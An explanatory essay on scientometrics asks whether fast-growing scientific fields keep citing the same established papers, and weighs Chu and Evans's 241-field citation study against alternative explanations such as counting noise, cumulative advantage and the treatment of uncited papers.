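# Do Growing Scientific Fields Fix Their Attention on Established Work?

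## What citations record and what it means for a field to have a canon

Scientometrics is the quantitative study of science through the records that research leaves behind, mainly publications and their references. One open question is whether new ideas replace old ones faster as researchers publish more papers each year. Some studies suggest that as a field publishes more, its members go on citing the same well-known works, and newer papers seldom join them. Related studies report that papers and patents have become less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century, though critics dispute both the data and the measure. The question matters to any fast-growing field, including AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm.

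Nearly all the evidence consists of citations. A citation is a reference in one document to another, usually a short mark in the text with a full entry in a list at the end. Databases such as the Web of Science collect these lists, so anyone with access can count how many later papers cite a given work, and in which years. The counts are harder to interpret than to obtain, because authors cite for different reasons.

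### Why authors cite

Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies of this question and described two traditional theories of why scientists cite. The normative theory, from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, holds that they cite mainly to give credit. Social constructivists hold that they also cite to persuade, because a reference to a respected work helps protect a claim from attack. The review also covers more specific motives, including showing the tradition an author belongs to, citing colleagues in the hope that they will return the favor, and impressing an editor. Scientists may cite for several of these reasons in a single paper. A chemist may cite the source of an experimental method to give credit, a famous review to persuade readers that the problem is important, and the founding paper of a school to show where the work belongs.

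Some researchers admit to citing for less scholarly reasons. Of the roughly 200 researchers surveyed in *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 46 percent said they cite work partly because its authors are popular, and 32 percent partly because they need to cite journals where they hope to publish. About 11 percent said they copy references from other papers' lists without reading the works, a habit that people probably under-report.

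Many citations mark little influence on the work that cites them. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors about two references each from a paper of their own, and the authors rated 54 percent of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. In the studies reviewed by Tahamtan and Bornmann that classify citations by analyzing the text, only about 10 to 15 percent count as influential. The difference is mostly due to how much influence a citation must show to be counted. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' statistical model, the probability that a reference had "major" influence is 6 percent if it has one citation and 21 percent if it has 10,000. Famous works therefore seem to shape research more per citation than obscure ones, which is evidence against a purely cynical reading of citations.

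A citation does not imply agreement either. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the citations in 1,746 papers on natural language processing. About 21 percent supported the citing paper's argument, 19 percent named a rival method or a finding that the citing authors disputed or hoped to beat, and 60 percent only mentioned the work as background.

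A citation count therefore records attention. It shows that authors knew of a work, or at least of its title, but not whether they thought it was good. A flawed paper that many researchers correct can collect as many citations as a sound one that many rely on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) go further in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, arguing that measures built on citations cannot be interpreted at all without a clear understanding of why researchers cite. That seems right for studies that infer originality or quality from citation patterns. It is too strong for studies of where attention goes, which need only a rough link between citing a work and noticing it.

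### Canon, field size and two measures

A field's canon is the small set of most-cited works that its members expect one another to know and refer to. Researchers have to choose a cutoff for this set. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), a study of 241 fields, uses the 50 most-cited papers for one test and the top 0.1 percent for another. In a field with 20,000 citable papers, the top 0.1 percent is 20 papers.

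A paper can be heavily cited without being regarded as one of the big ideas of its field. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) notes that a 1951 paper on a method for measuring protein topped a 2014 ranking of the most-cited papers in all of science. Thousands of biologists use such a method without considering it a big idea. The same article notes that the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters*, by contrast, are not methods papers, and that one of them helped its lead author win a Nobel Prize for the blue LED.

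Field size, written N, is the number of papers published in a field in one year. If a field had 2,000 new papers in 2020 and 6,000 in 2025, its N tripled, no matter how many older papers it had.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the papers share the citations. It runs from 0, where every paper has the same number, to 1, where one paper has them all. For n papers with citation counts x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, the formula is

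G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Suppose five papers have 1, 1, 1, 2 and 15 citations, for a total of 20 and a mean of 4. The absolute differences between all 25 ordered pairs of papers, including each paper paired with itself, add up to 116. Dividing by 2 × 25 × 4 = 200 gives a Gini coefficient (G) of 0.58. G would be 0 if each paper had four citations and 0.8 if one paper had all 20. The maximum for n papers is 1 − 1/n, which is almost 1 in a field of thousands of papers.

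Rank correlation measures how closely the order of a list in one year matches its order in the next. The usual version is Spearman's. If d is the number of places each paper has moved, and no papers tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five papers are ranked one to five. If none of them moves, ρ is 1. If two neighbors swap places, ρ is 0.9. If the leader drops to last and the other four each move up one, ρ is 0, even though those four are still in the same order. A complete reversal gives −1. The number of citations separating first place from second does not affect ρ.

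### Cumulative advantage

Much of the inequality in citations may be self-reinforcing. Merton gave the best-known account of this in 1968 and named it the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. Eminent researchers get far more credit than unknown ones for comparable contributions. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (Merton, 1988) describes a case that comes close to a natural comparison. The geneticists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote two papers together, published them back to back and alternated the order of their names. The paper with Hubby as senior author had about 310 citations, and the one with Lewontin, who was then far better known to the papers' readers, had about 525. They attributed the difference to reputation. The comparison is imperfect because one paper described a method and the other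 its results.

Cumulative advantage is the process by which work that is already cited attracts further citations because it is cited. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modelled it mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In the simplest version, each paper starts as an urn with one red ball and one black. Drawing red counts as a citation, and the ball goes back in with another red one. After a black ball is drawn, the paper receives no more citations. The chance of another citation after n of them is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it rises from one half to two thirds to three quarters. Out of 1,000 papers, on average, 500 would receive no citations, 100 would receive nine or more, and 10 would receive 99 or more.

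Every urn was identical at the start, so steep inequality does not require any difference in merit. Real papers do differ in merit, and the model cannot show how much of their inequality comes from that. Price's fuller model drops the stopping rule and assigns new citations in proportion to those a paper already has. It counts publication itself as the first citation, so that new papers have a chance. The model matches only half of the Gospel verse, because success brings more success but a paper that nobody cites this year loses nothing.

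### How fast the literature is growing

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for a journal), received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Single fields can grow faster. *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* (Avasthi, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category increased more than sixfold over those last two years.

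On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the server improves its moderation, and names AI tools as one cause of the surge in submissions. So far the limit has not reduced the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for October. That is 4 percent more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1 percent. One month is too little to judge by, but the rule has an obvious gap. It applies only to the submitter, not to co-authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expected from the start.

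AI tools may change which works papers cite as well as how many papers are written. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from their 1,746 papers and had six language models fill the gaps. The models picked works that were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors had chosen, though models released after 2025 may behave differently. In another test, reported in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models received random selections of 30 papers from a fixed set of 120. Every model concentrated its citations on certain papers far more than random choice would, while human experts given the same selections showed no comparable effect. Cumulative advantage cannot explain that result, because a citation in one round did not affect which papers appeared in the next. Citations also become a weaker measure of attention when models supply them, since those references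 may not reflect any reader's attention.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of growing fields tend to run together three claims:

- **Concentration:** a few works take a large share of the citations. The Gini coefficient measures this.
- **Slow turnover:** the same works stay at the top year after year. Rank correlation measures this.
- **Declining disruptiveness:** new work less often displaces what it builds on. The usual measure is the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing that work's own references.

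Any of the three can hold without the others. One reason readers take them for a single finding is that Chu and Evans predict all three for large fields. In the earlier example of five papers with 1, 1, 1, 2 and 15 citations, suppose that next year a different paper gets the 15 and the old leader gets one. The Gini coefficient is still 0.58, but the most cited paper has changed, as might happen in a field driven by fashion. Now suppose that five papers receive 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 citations every year, in the same order. The rank correlation is 1, but the Gini coefficient is only 0.2.

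Disruptiveness can also change independently of which papers are cited most. If authors began citing each new paper together with its predecessors, as a courtesy or because reference lists had grown longer, the disruptiveness index would fall even if the same papers remained the most cited. The top 50 papers might also stay the same for decades while one technique after another went out of use in the field's specialties.

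Slow turnover, even where it is real, is not necessarily bad. By Chu and Evans's count, the most-cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, had led its field every year since 1982, yet they concede that the field was hardly stagnant over that period. Sociologists still cite Durkheim and Marx more than almost anyone, and Larrègue and Gingras leave open whether this holds sociology back. A lasting canon may consist of results that have survived every attempt to overturn them, or of tools that nobody has needed to replace. It may even be why a field grew. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans allow that small fields may try various lines of inquiry until they settle on a fruitful canon, which then attracts people.

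A field could have a rank correlation of 0.9 because its established work is sound or because it has run out of new ideas, and telling which requires evidence from outside the citation lists. Chu and Evans cite economists who found that comparable scientific gains now take far more effort and money than they once did. That finding is equally consistent with stagnation and with the easier discoveries having come first.

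## Theories of why a larger field might change more slowly

Researchers disagree about why a field's canon might settle as the field grows. The cause could be the number of papers published each year, the total stock of knowledge, the way scientists copy one another, or the quality of the canon itself. Limiting new papers would help only if the cause is the number published each year.

### Cumulative advantage

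The simplest candidate is cumulative advantage. In Price's fuller model, each new paper cites m earlier ones on average. A paper's chance of receiving each reference is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations it already has and r is a positive constant that lets uncited papers be cited. In a field of two papers, one with 10 citations and the other with 1, setting r to 1 gives weights of 11 and 2. The first paper therefore has an 11/13 chance (about 85 percent) of getting the next citation. If it does, its chance of getting the one after that rises to 12/14 (about 86 percent).

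Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, works out where this leads. Once there are many papers, the fraction with k citations falls off roughly as k^−α for large k, a pattern known as a power law, with

α = 2 + r/m.

The length of reference lists enters this formula through m, but the number of papers does not appear in it. For a pure power law, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the share W of all citations that go to the top fraction P of papers:

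W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1)).

When α is 3, the top 1 percent of papers have 10 percent of the citations, whether the field has 10,000 papers or a million. The rule therefore produces inequality that doesn't depend on field size. But if the length of reference lists, m, doubled and r stayed the same, α would fall to 2.5 and the top 1 percent would have about 22 percent of the citations. A growing field could therefore become more unequal just because its authors cite more.

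The model predicts slow turnover in fields of every size. The first papers on a topic collect citations because there is little else to cite, and their lead then compounds. Newman compared this prediction with 2,407 papers on network theory from 1998 to 2008. The first tenth of them averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26 and the last tenth 0.08. These figures probably exaggerate the early lead, because the data set consisted of five early, well-cited papers and the papers that cited them. Research on "strange matter" in particle physics showed a similar lead over 24 years. Research on adult neural stem cells showed none, perhaps because it was part of an established field rather than the start of a new one. Some later papers also received far more citations than the model predicts.

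A larger field can have a steadier citation ranking even if researchers cite papers in the same way. Suppose the two leading papers in a small field average 12 and 10 citations a year, and citations arrive independently. The second paper will finish ahead by chance in about three years out of ten. In a field a hundred times larger, with averages of 1,200 and 1,000, that would almost never happen. A higher rank correlation in large fields is therefore weak evidence that attention has become fixed on established papers, unless researchers allow for this effect.

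It is also hard to show from citation records that cumulative advantage operates at all. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, points out that papers may differ in how many citations they attract each year. If a useful paper gets 20 citations a year and a less useful one gets 2, they will have 100 and 10 after five years, and will get 20 and 2 again in the sixth. Past citations would then predict future ones perfectly without causing any of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change how popular a paper appears without changing the paper itself.

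One variant of the rule would make a field's size matter. *Organization of Growing Random Networks* shows that if an item's pull on new links rises more than proportionally with the links it already has, a single item eventually connects to almost all the others. Traag cites an estimate by Higham and colleagues that a paper's pull rises with its citations to a power between 1.0 (exactly proportional) and 1.2. Even a power slightly above 1 would make concentration increase as papers accumulate. But in the model behind that estimate, papers also lose pull as they age, which works against any paper dominating permanently. The relevant size would also be the total number of papers ever published, not N.

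### Overloaded readers and crowded ideas

Chu and Evans attribute slow change to the size of the field itself, through two mechanisms. The first is cognitive overload. Reviewers and readers who face more papers than they can judge on their merits fall back on shortcuts, such as asking which well-known work a new paper resembles. A paper that resembles nothing familiar is less likely to get published, read or cited. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a famous paper, which they cite as an "intellectual badge", and by avoiding ideas that they cannot present this way. Most new papers then cite famous papers, even when they draw little on them.

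If overload is the cause, the same scientist should cite the canon more as the field gets more crowded. If scientists keep the habits they learned in training, the size of the field when they entered it should matter more. Chu and Evans report that the size of the field at the time of publication has a much stronger effect, which favors overload over training. However, experienced scientists might also cite the canon more because it has proved its worth. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving reviewers the same unusual paper alongside either a few or many other submissions.

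The other mechanism is crowding, in which new ideas arrive too fast for any of them to spread through the field. The general idea is older. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) recounts that in 1998 the sociologist Randall Collins described intellectual life as a zero-sum struggle for attention. Chu and Evans explain crowding with a sandpile model from physics, in which a grain represents a new paper and an avalanche across the whole pile represents a change in what the whole field reads. If someone drops one grain at a time and lets the pile settle after each, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If the grains fall quickly, small avalanches interfere with one another and none crosses the pile.

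The analogy has several weak points. For the physics, Chu and Evans cite an earlier paper that Chu co-wrote. Adami and Chu, in *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes*, treat an avalanche as a family tree in which each event triggers b further events on average, where

b = 1/(1 + R_c/R_p).

R_c is the rate at which new competitors arrive, and R_p is the rate at which existing groups grow. The average tree has 1/(1 − b) members, which is 101 if R_c is a hundredth of R_p and 2 if the rates are equal.

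The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates. In science, the people who write the competing papers also read and cite. If a field doubles its researchers, papers and citations together, both rates double and b stays the same. This objection does not rule out a weaker version of the argument. If there are twice as many scientists and papers, and each scientist reads no more than before, a typical paper reaches the same number of readers but half as large a share of the field. That would make it harder for a new paper to become common knowledge.

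Adami and Chu also note that sandpiles reach their special state only because the experimenter waits for each avalanche to end before adding more grains. Scientists don't wait like that, even in the smallest fields. Adding grains quickly also doesn't leave a pile stuck. In *Avalanche Merging and Continuous Flow in a Sandpile Model*, Corral and Paczuski added grains faster in a simulation until the avalanches merged into a continuous flow. For a scientific field, that would suggest constant change. However, the flowing pile's height varied only within a thin layer, a little like new papers passing over an undisturbed canon, which fits Chu and Evans's argument. The analogy is poor evidence for either outcome because it fits both.

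Models of attention are more relevant. *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2013) describes a social network in which each user's screen holds one item. At each step, a random user either posts something new, with probability μ, or reposts the item on their screen, and the post replaces the item on each follower's screen. A few items become hugely popular although none is better than the rest. If every user has ten followers, the most popular items reach roughly 18,000 posts when μ is 1 percent, but only about 180 when μ is 10 percent. The number of users, which the model assumes to be very large, does not affect these limits. Crowding therefore occurs in this model, but it depends on the proportion of posts that are new.

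Chae, Yook and Kim (2013), in *Phase transitions in Paradigm models*, do find an effect of size, though a different one. Their simulated agents either invent ideas or pass them to neighbors, and too much invention leaves many ideas with small followings and none dominant. In one version, on a random network, this happens at about a seventh of the innovation rate when the community is ten times larger. The agents never return to an idea they have held before, so the model rules out a lasting canon by assumption.

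Crowding can therefore explain why new ideas fail to rise, but Chu and Evans's theory needs overload to explain why old ones stay on top. With crowding alone, the canon's share of citations should fall or stay flat as a field grows. If overload also pushes authors toward famous papers, the share should rise.

### Scientists who copy success

Overloaded readers might also judge ideas by how successful they appear. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, tested the effects of this habit in 2,301 computer simulations. In each, 20 to 200 simulated scientists studied an artificial world of three to eight variables, in which noise surrounded patches of regular structure. A scientist chose a combination of variables, observed a value and fitted a small neural network to the data. This network, which served as the scientist's theory, had three to eight internal units, each able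 to capture one regularity.

Only some of the scientists interacted in each of the 300 rounds, and when two exchanged data, they shared only their most recent experiments. Scientists whose theories performed poorly were the most likely to copy some of the units in another scientist's network. Scientists could also favor members of their own community, to a degree that varied between runs. Success bias was how strongly they preferred theories that appeared to perform well. They could judge a theory only by how well it fit data already collected (its perceived success), while Louis and Dubova could also test it on new samples from the artificial world (its actual success).

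The scientists overrated their theories with or without social learning, and did so more as the number of variables grew. Success bias had a weak positive correlation with average perceived success (0.17) and almost none with average actual success (−0.05). But stronger success bias went with better theories in the worst quarter (0.36) and worse theories in the best quarter (−0.57). In the worst quarter, the median error was 114 with strong success bias and 168 with none. In the best quarter, it was 88 with strong bias and 68 with none, even though the biased communities in that comparison were good at recognizing good theories. Louis and Dubova attribute the loss partly to lower diversity, because scientists who copied the same apparent successes stopped exploring alternatives that might have turned out better.

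They then had an optimization program choose the settings that would maximize perceived success. The chosen settings combined strong success bias with the most flexible theories, which fit noise easily. These settings ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success. They also produced a Gini coefficient of 0.69 for influence among the model's scientists, within the range of 0.63 to 0.80 that Louis and Dubova calculated from authors' citations in five real fields. This match only weakly supports the model, because the range is wide and many other processes, including Price's urns, produce high inequality.

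The study provides limited evidence about growth. The number of scientists varied between runs, but Louis and Dubova report no effect of it. Each run also had 2,500 experiments in total, or 125 per scientist in a community of 20 and 12 or 13 in a community of 200. The simulations show how copying can narrow a field, but they would explain slower change in larger fields only if scientists there copy success more, which is plausible if they have less time to judge ideas for themselves.

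The failure of a celebrated result can also help distinguish copying success from cumulative advantage. Scientists who follow apparent success should leave the topic quickly, whereas under pure cumulative advantage the old citations would keep attracting new ones. The response to the cardiologist Piero Anversa's work on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells fits the first pattern. The work attracted enormous early attention, but other researchers could not replicate it. Journals retracted more than 30 papers, and citations to the subfield dropped.

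*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar bubbles in 28,504 biomedical subfields. It measured how distant citing authors were from cited authors in the network of scientific collaboration. Attention was more likely to collapse in subfields where this distance was small. A drop in distance from one standard deviation above average to one below was associated with 74 percent higher odds of collapse. Because the study defined a collapse as one of the most extreme 0.5 percent of declines, some subfields had to qualify, so it cannot show how common bubbles are. It does show that an idea can attract heavy attention without becoming established.

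### The burden of knowledge

In the economist Benjamin Jones's theory of the burden of knowledge, newcomers to a field must master earlier discoveries before they can add to them. As knowledge accumulates, they must train for longer, specialize more narrowly or join larger teams, and fewer of them may understand enough of the field to replace its foundations.

*Displacing Science* (2024) adds that combining ideas and displacing them may call for different ways of thinking. A large memory helps with combining ideas, which is why large teams do it well. Displacing an old idea may require researchers to forget some of what they know. According to the paper, a lighter burden of knowledge helped young scientists and small teams reach the frontier sooner during the rise of quantum mechanics. The idea about forgetting is speculative, and the burden-of-knowledge theory does not depend on it.

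Burden and overload usually increase together, because fields that publish more each year also accumulate more work to learn. One way to distinguish their effects is to study a field whose annual output, N, has fallen. Overload should ease soon after the drop, while the burden remains. Another is to study a young field with a very high N, where readers are overloaded but have relatively little to learn before reaching the frontier. If burden is what slows change, such a field should still replace its leading ideas quickly. The burden theory also implies that scientists will make their first important contributions later in their careers, which the overload theory does not.

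### The case for a stable canon

A lasting canon may also be a sign of health, and a fruitful one may be why the field grew. Timing would help to test this, because the most-cited list should settle before the field expands if a good canon attracts researchers, and afterwards if growth entrenches the canon. Chu and Evans find effects of field size beyond those of time, but that does not show which caused the other, because a field can find its canon early or late. Better evidence would come from growth unrelated to a field's promise, such as a university expansion that added researchers in every subject.

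The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn gave a more general defense of shared foundations in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists learn from exemplars, which are solved problems that show what a good question and a good answer look like. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) summarizes the main requirement as agreement on which questions are important and which methods can legitimately answer them. This agreement lets members of a field divide up the work and build on one another's results instead of continuing to argue about fundamentals. *The Legend of Cosmological Homogeneity* (2008) likewise holds that consensus usually helps science by organizing knowledge, prompting new questions and coordinating research. But it warns that repeated use can turn an assumption into a "fact", so consensus can also hide a field's mistakes.

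Kuhn expected every canon to be replaced eventually. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes his view that researchers extend a shared framework step by step until unexplained results pile up and cause a crisis. Established leaders may resist a new framework because they have so much invested in the old one, a claim that researchers have tested by studying what happens after star scientists die. If unexplained results cause crises, a larger field might reach a crisis sooner because more people are doing the work that uncovers such results. Kuhn's account would then predict that the most-cited list stays stable for a long time and then changes rapidly, whereas Chu and Evans's theory predicts that the list will stay stable as long as the field stays large. A few decades of data may not be enough to distinguish these predictions.

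Citation lists are also an imperfect record of what a field takes for granted. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* notes that a paradigm, Kuhn's term for a field's shared framework, rarely sits in a single publication. Some ideas also become so widely accepted that authors stop citing their source. Traag gives the example of the Nash equilibrium, which authors now often mention without citing John Nash's work. A field's list of most-cited papers could therefore stay the same through a change of paradigm, or change without one.

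### More papers as more chances

All of this conflicts with the ordinary expectation that more research brings more progress. If each paper independently has a probability p of containing a breakthrough, the chance of at least one among N papers is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 10 percent for 1,000 papers and 63 percent for 10,000. The best paper should also get better as N increases. If the value of papers follows a power law with an exponent of 3, a formula in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* for the largest value in a sample implies that the best of 100,000 papers is on average about ten times as valuable as the best of 1,000. That matters a great deal if progress depends mainly on the best work, as Louis and Dubova believe it does in science.

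The argument assumes that additional papers are as likely to be good as earlier ones, and that other scientists will notice the good ones. Chu and Evans dispute both assumptions, since they expect authors in crowded fields to avoid unusual ideas and readers to overlook them. Citation counts alone cannot settle the matter, because they would look the same whether a breakthrough was overlooked or never made. A more informative test would track work whose value later became clear from something other than citations, such as a medical treatment based on it. If more papers simply mean more chances of a breakthrough, such work should become more common as a field grows and should take no longer to be recognized.

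## Citation counts in 241 fields: the study by Chu and Evans

Chu and Evans tested their theory on Web of Science records for 1960 to 2014, which include about 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations. The database sorts papers into 241 subjects, such as oncology and applied physics, and they treated each subject as a field. They counted the citations each paper received each year from new papers in the same subject. They could then compare large subjects with small ones, and the same subject at different sizes.

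Chu and Evans's theory makes six predictions about what happens when a field publishes more papers in a year. Citations should go disproportionately to the most-cited papers, and the list of those papers should change less. A new paper should have a smaller chance of joining the list, and the few that do should join quickly rather than by gradually accumulating citations. The other two predictions concern the disruption index. The data matched all six predictions, but the study was observational, so it shows only that field size and citation patterns are correlated.

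### Larger shares for the most-cited papers

Chu and Evans illustrate the first prediction with electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject in the data. Its most-cited papers took a growing share of citations as the field grew:

| Papers published per year | Share of top 0.1% | Share of top 1% | Share of bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
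| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Across all subjects, the Gini coefficient also rose with size, to about 0.5 in the largest fields.

The figure of 43.7 percent is surprisingly high. Many papers in any field receive no citations in a given year, so the bottom half of all papers should receive almost no citations. The calculation almost certainly covers only papers cited at least once that year, and most of these probably had exactly one citation. If every paper in the bottom half had one, the average was 0.5/0.437, or 1.14 citations per paper. By the same reasoning, the average in fields publishing 100,000 papers a year was nearly 2.5.

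Leaving out uncited papers can make inequality appear to rise when relative popularity has not changed. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 papers are 20 times as popular as the rest, and citations arrive at random. In a quiet year, an ordinary paper averages 0.1 citations and a popular one 2. In a busy year, they average 1 and 20. Among papers with at least one citation, the top 1 percent's share of citations rises from 4 percent in the quiet year to 12 percent in the busy one, the bottom half's share falls from 43 to 27 percent, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.13 to 0.35. But among all 100,000 papers, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.91 to 0.59.

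Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found the same reversal in real data. Like Chu and Evans, they looked at the references that papers made in each year. Between 1980 and 2020, the Gini coefficient rose by 4 to 7 percent when they excluded uncited papers and fell by 5 to 8 percent when they included them. These are changes over time rather than differences between large and small fields, so they do not refute the first prediction, but they show that including uncited papers can reverse the result.

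Including uncited papers creates a bias of its own. In *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) simulated fields in which the most popular papers were always 64 times as likely to receive a citation as the least popular. The Gini coefficient fell as the numbers of papers and citations grew, even though the rule for awarding citations stayed the same. They propose drawing random samples with equal numbers of papers and citations from each year or field, and measuring inequality in those samples. In real data, this correction removed most of the apparent differences between broad fields. Applying it to the 241 subjects would show how much of Chu and Evans's first result remains.

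### A list that changes less

To test the second prediction, Chu and Evans took each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and compared their citation ranking that year with their ranking the next. The predicted rank correlation is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000.

Chu and Evans attribute the steadier list of most-cited papers in large fields to differences in how quickly papers lose citations. They grouped papers by citation rank in one year and used regressions to estimate how many citations each group kept the next year. In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent kept all of their citations on average. Papers just below the top 1 percent lost about 17 percent a year, and those at the fifth percentile and below lost close to a quarter. In small fields, even the most-cited papers lost citations at nearly the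 same rate as the others.

Much of this contrast could be counting noise, the chance variation that reorders papers in small fields more often than in large ones. If citations arrive independently and two papers average a and b a year, with b the larger, the chance that the less popular paper comes out ahead in a given year is roughly

Φ(−(b − a)/√(a + b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For averages of 20 and 24, the chance is about 27 percent. For 200 and 240, which have the same ratio, it is about 3 percent.

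Similar reasoning gives a rough idea of how far noise could move the correlation for a whole list. Take a fixed set of papers whose long-run averages have mean m and variance V. The correlation between one year's counts and the next year's is

r = V/(V + m),

where the m in the denominator comes from random variation. A correlation of 0.25 means that V is a third of m. Now make the field 100 times larger. If citations follow a power law with an exponent of 3, the leading papers will average about ten times as many citations as before. That multiplies m by 10 and V by 100, so V is now 10/3 of m and r is 0.77. Chu and Evans found 0.74.

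The agreement is partly luck. The calculation uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, takes the starting value of 0.25 from the data, and ignores real changes in popularity. But it shows that random noise in the citation counts could by itself produce a rise about as large as the one Chu and Evans report.

The general principle already appears in work on rankings. *Stochastic equations and cities* (2023) states that, for ranks to be stable, fluctuations must be small compared with the gaps between neighbors in the ranking. *The Z-index* (2013) ranked scientists by a different index and found that those with few publications changed places more than others, which it attributed to noisier scores. Chu and Evans acknowledge that natural fluctuations can upset rankings, but treat the stability of large fields as a change in how attention works.

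Researchers could separate the two explanations by deleting citations at random from the large fields until their leading papers had as few citations as those in small fields. If the large fields still had higher rank correlations, noise could not be the whole explanation. Chu and Evans released summaries for each subject and year, which are too coarse for this test. It requires the underlying records from Clarivate, which supplies the Web of Science.

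The estimates of how citations fade have a related weakness. Chu and Evans ranked papers by their citations in the first of the two years, so the top group includes some that were cited unusually often that year and will tend to fall back. Suppose 100 papers all average 10 citations a year. The highest count in a given year will be about 19, and the paper that gets it will average 10 the next year, an apparent loss of almost half. If all 100 papers average 1,000 citations, the highest count will be about 1,080 and the apparent loss only 7 percent. Top papers would therefore seem to fade faster in small fields, where they get fewer citations. Ranking papers by an earlier year's citations, and then comparing the two years after it, would remove this bias.

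Some of the persistence is probably real. *Power-law citation distributions are not scale-free* (2017) tracked citations to physics papers published in 1984. The citation rate of ordinary papers rose for a year or two and then slowly declined, while highly cited papers kept a steady rate and the 40 most cited gained citations faster as they aged. One lucky year cannot explain such a lasting pattern, though choosing papers by their eventual totals favors those that kept being cited. Because all these papers came from one discipline and one year, field size cannot explain the differences between them. A paper's citation rate may stop declining once it has enough citations, and more of the top 1 percent may reach that level in large fields.

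A shortage of reading time does not necessarily fix researchers' attention on the same papers. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, simulated researchers who could each read 120 papers and cite 40. When the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, their measure of citation inequality rose from 0.49 to 0.64, as Chu and Evans would expect. Turnover in the cited papers also rose, by 26 percent. The larger literature held more good papers, and researchers with different needs could substitute one for another. These results suggest that overload could increase concentration and turnover together, but the simulation did not add new papers over time, so it offers little evidence about how hard it is for new papers to gain attention.

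Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of ranking*, studied 30 rankings of many kinds, including universities, companies and English words, and found that the highest places were stable in most. A simple model reproduced the patterns by moving items to random places and replacing some with new ones. A stable top is therefore not in itself a sign of overloaded readers, though this does not explain why the top should be more stable in larger fields.

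### Fewer newcomers, and faster ones

The third prediction is that a new paper's chance of ever ranking in the top 0.1 percent of its field, even for one year, falls as the number of papers published in the same year rises. This holds both between fields in a given year and within single fields over time. Clancy points out in *Science is getting harder* that papers in smaller fields, but not in the largest ones, had a better than 0.1 percent chance of reaching the top 0.1 percent, which implies some turnover in the smaller fields.

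Clancy also notes that older papers have had longer to collect citations, so newer ones may not catch up even if they are just as good. This would seriously distort lifetime totals, but Chu and Evans mainly use the number of citations a paper receives in a single year. Luck is more of a concern, because a paper needs only one good year to qualify, and that is more likely to happen by chance where the most-cited papers have 10 citations than where they have 1,000.

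The third result also partly follows from the second, because a list that changes slowly has few openings. And the number of papers that succeed can rise even when each paper's chance falls. If a field publishes ten times as many papers and each paper's chance of eventually reaching the top 0.1 percent halves, five times as many will reach it, though the top 0.1 percent is also a longer list in a larger field.

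The fourth prediction is about how quickly successful papers rise. For papers published in 1980, a regression across subjects gives a median time of nine years in a field of 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field of 100,000. Few if any subjects can have been that large in 1980, so the second figure is probably an extrapolation. Chu and Evans conclude that papers in large fields do not show the gradual rise that would occur if scientists found them through other papers' reference lists. In Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), Chu describes entry to the canon of a large field as "predetermined socially rather than scholarly."

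A paper's fast rise in a large field is weak evidence that it didn't rise gradually. A field with 1,000 papers a year takes nine years to publish 9,000 papers, while a field with 100,000 a year takes about a month. If a paper's rise depends on how many later papers could cite it, the same gradual process will look sudden in the larger field. A result in Traag's review is consistent with this. Attention to papers seems to fade faster than it used to when researchers measure time in years, but the rate is stable when they measure time by the number of papers published.

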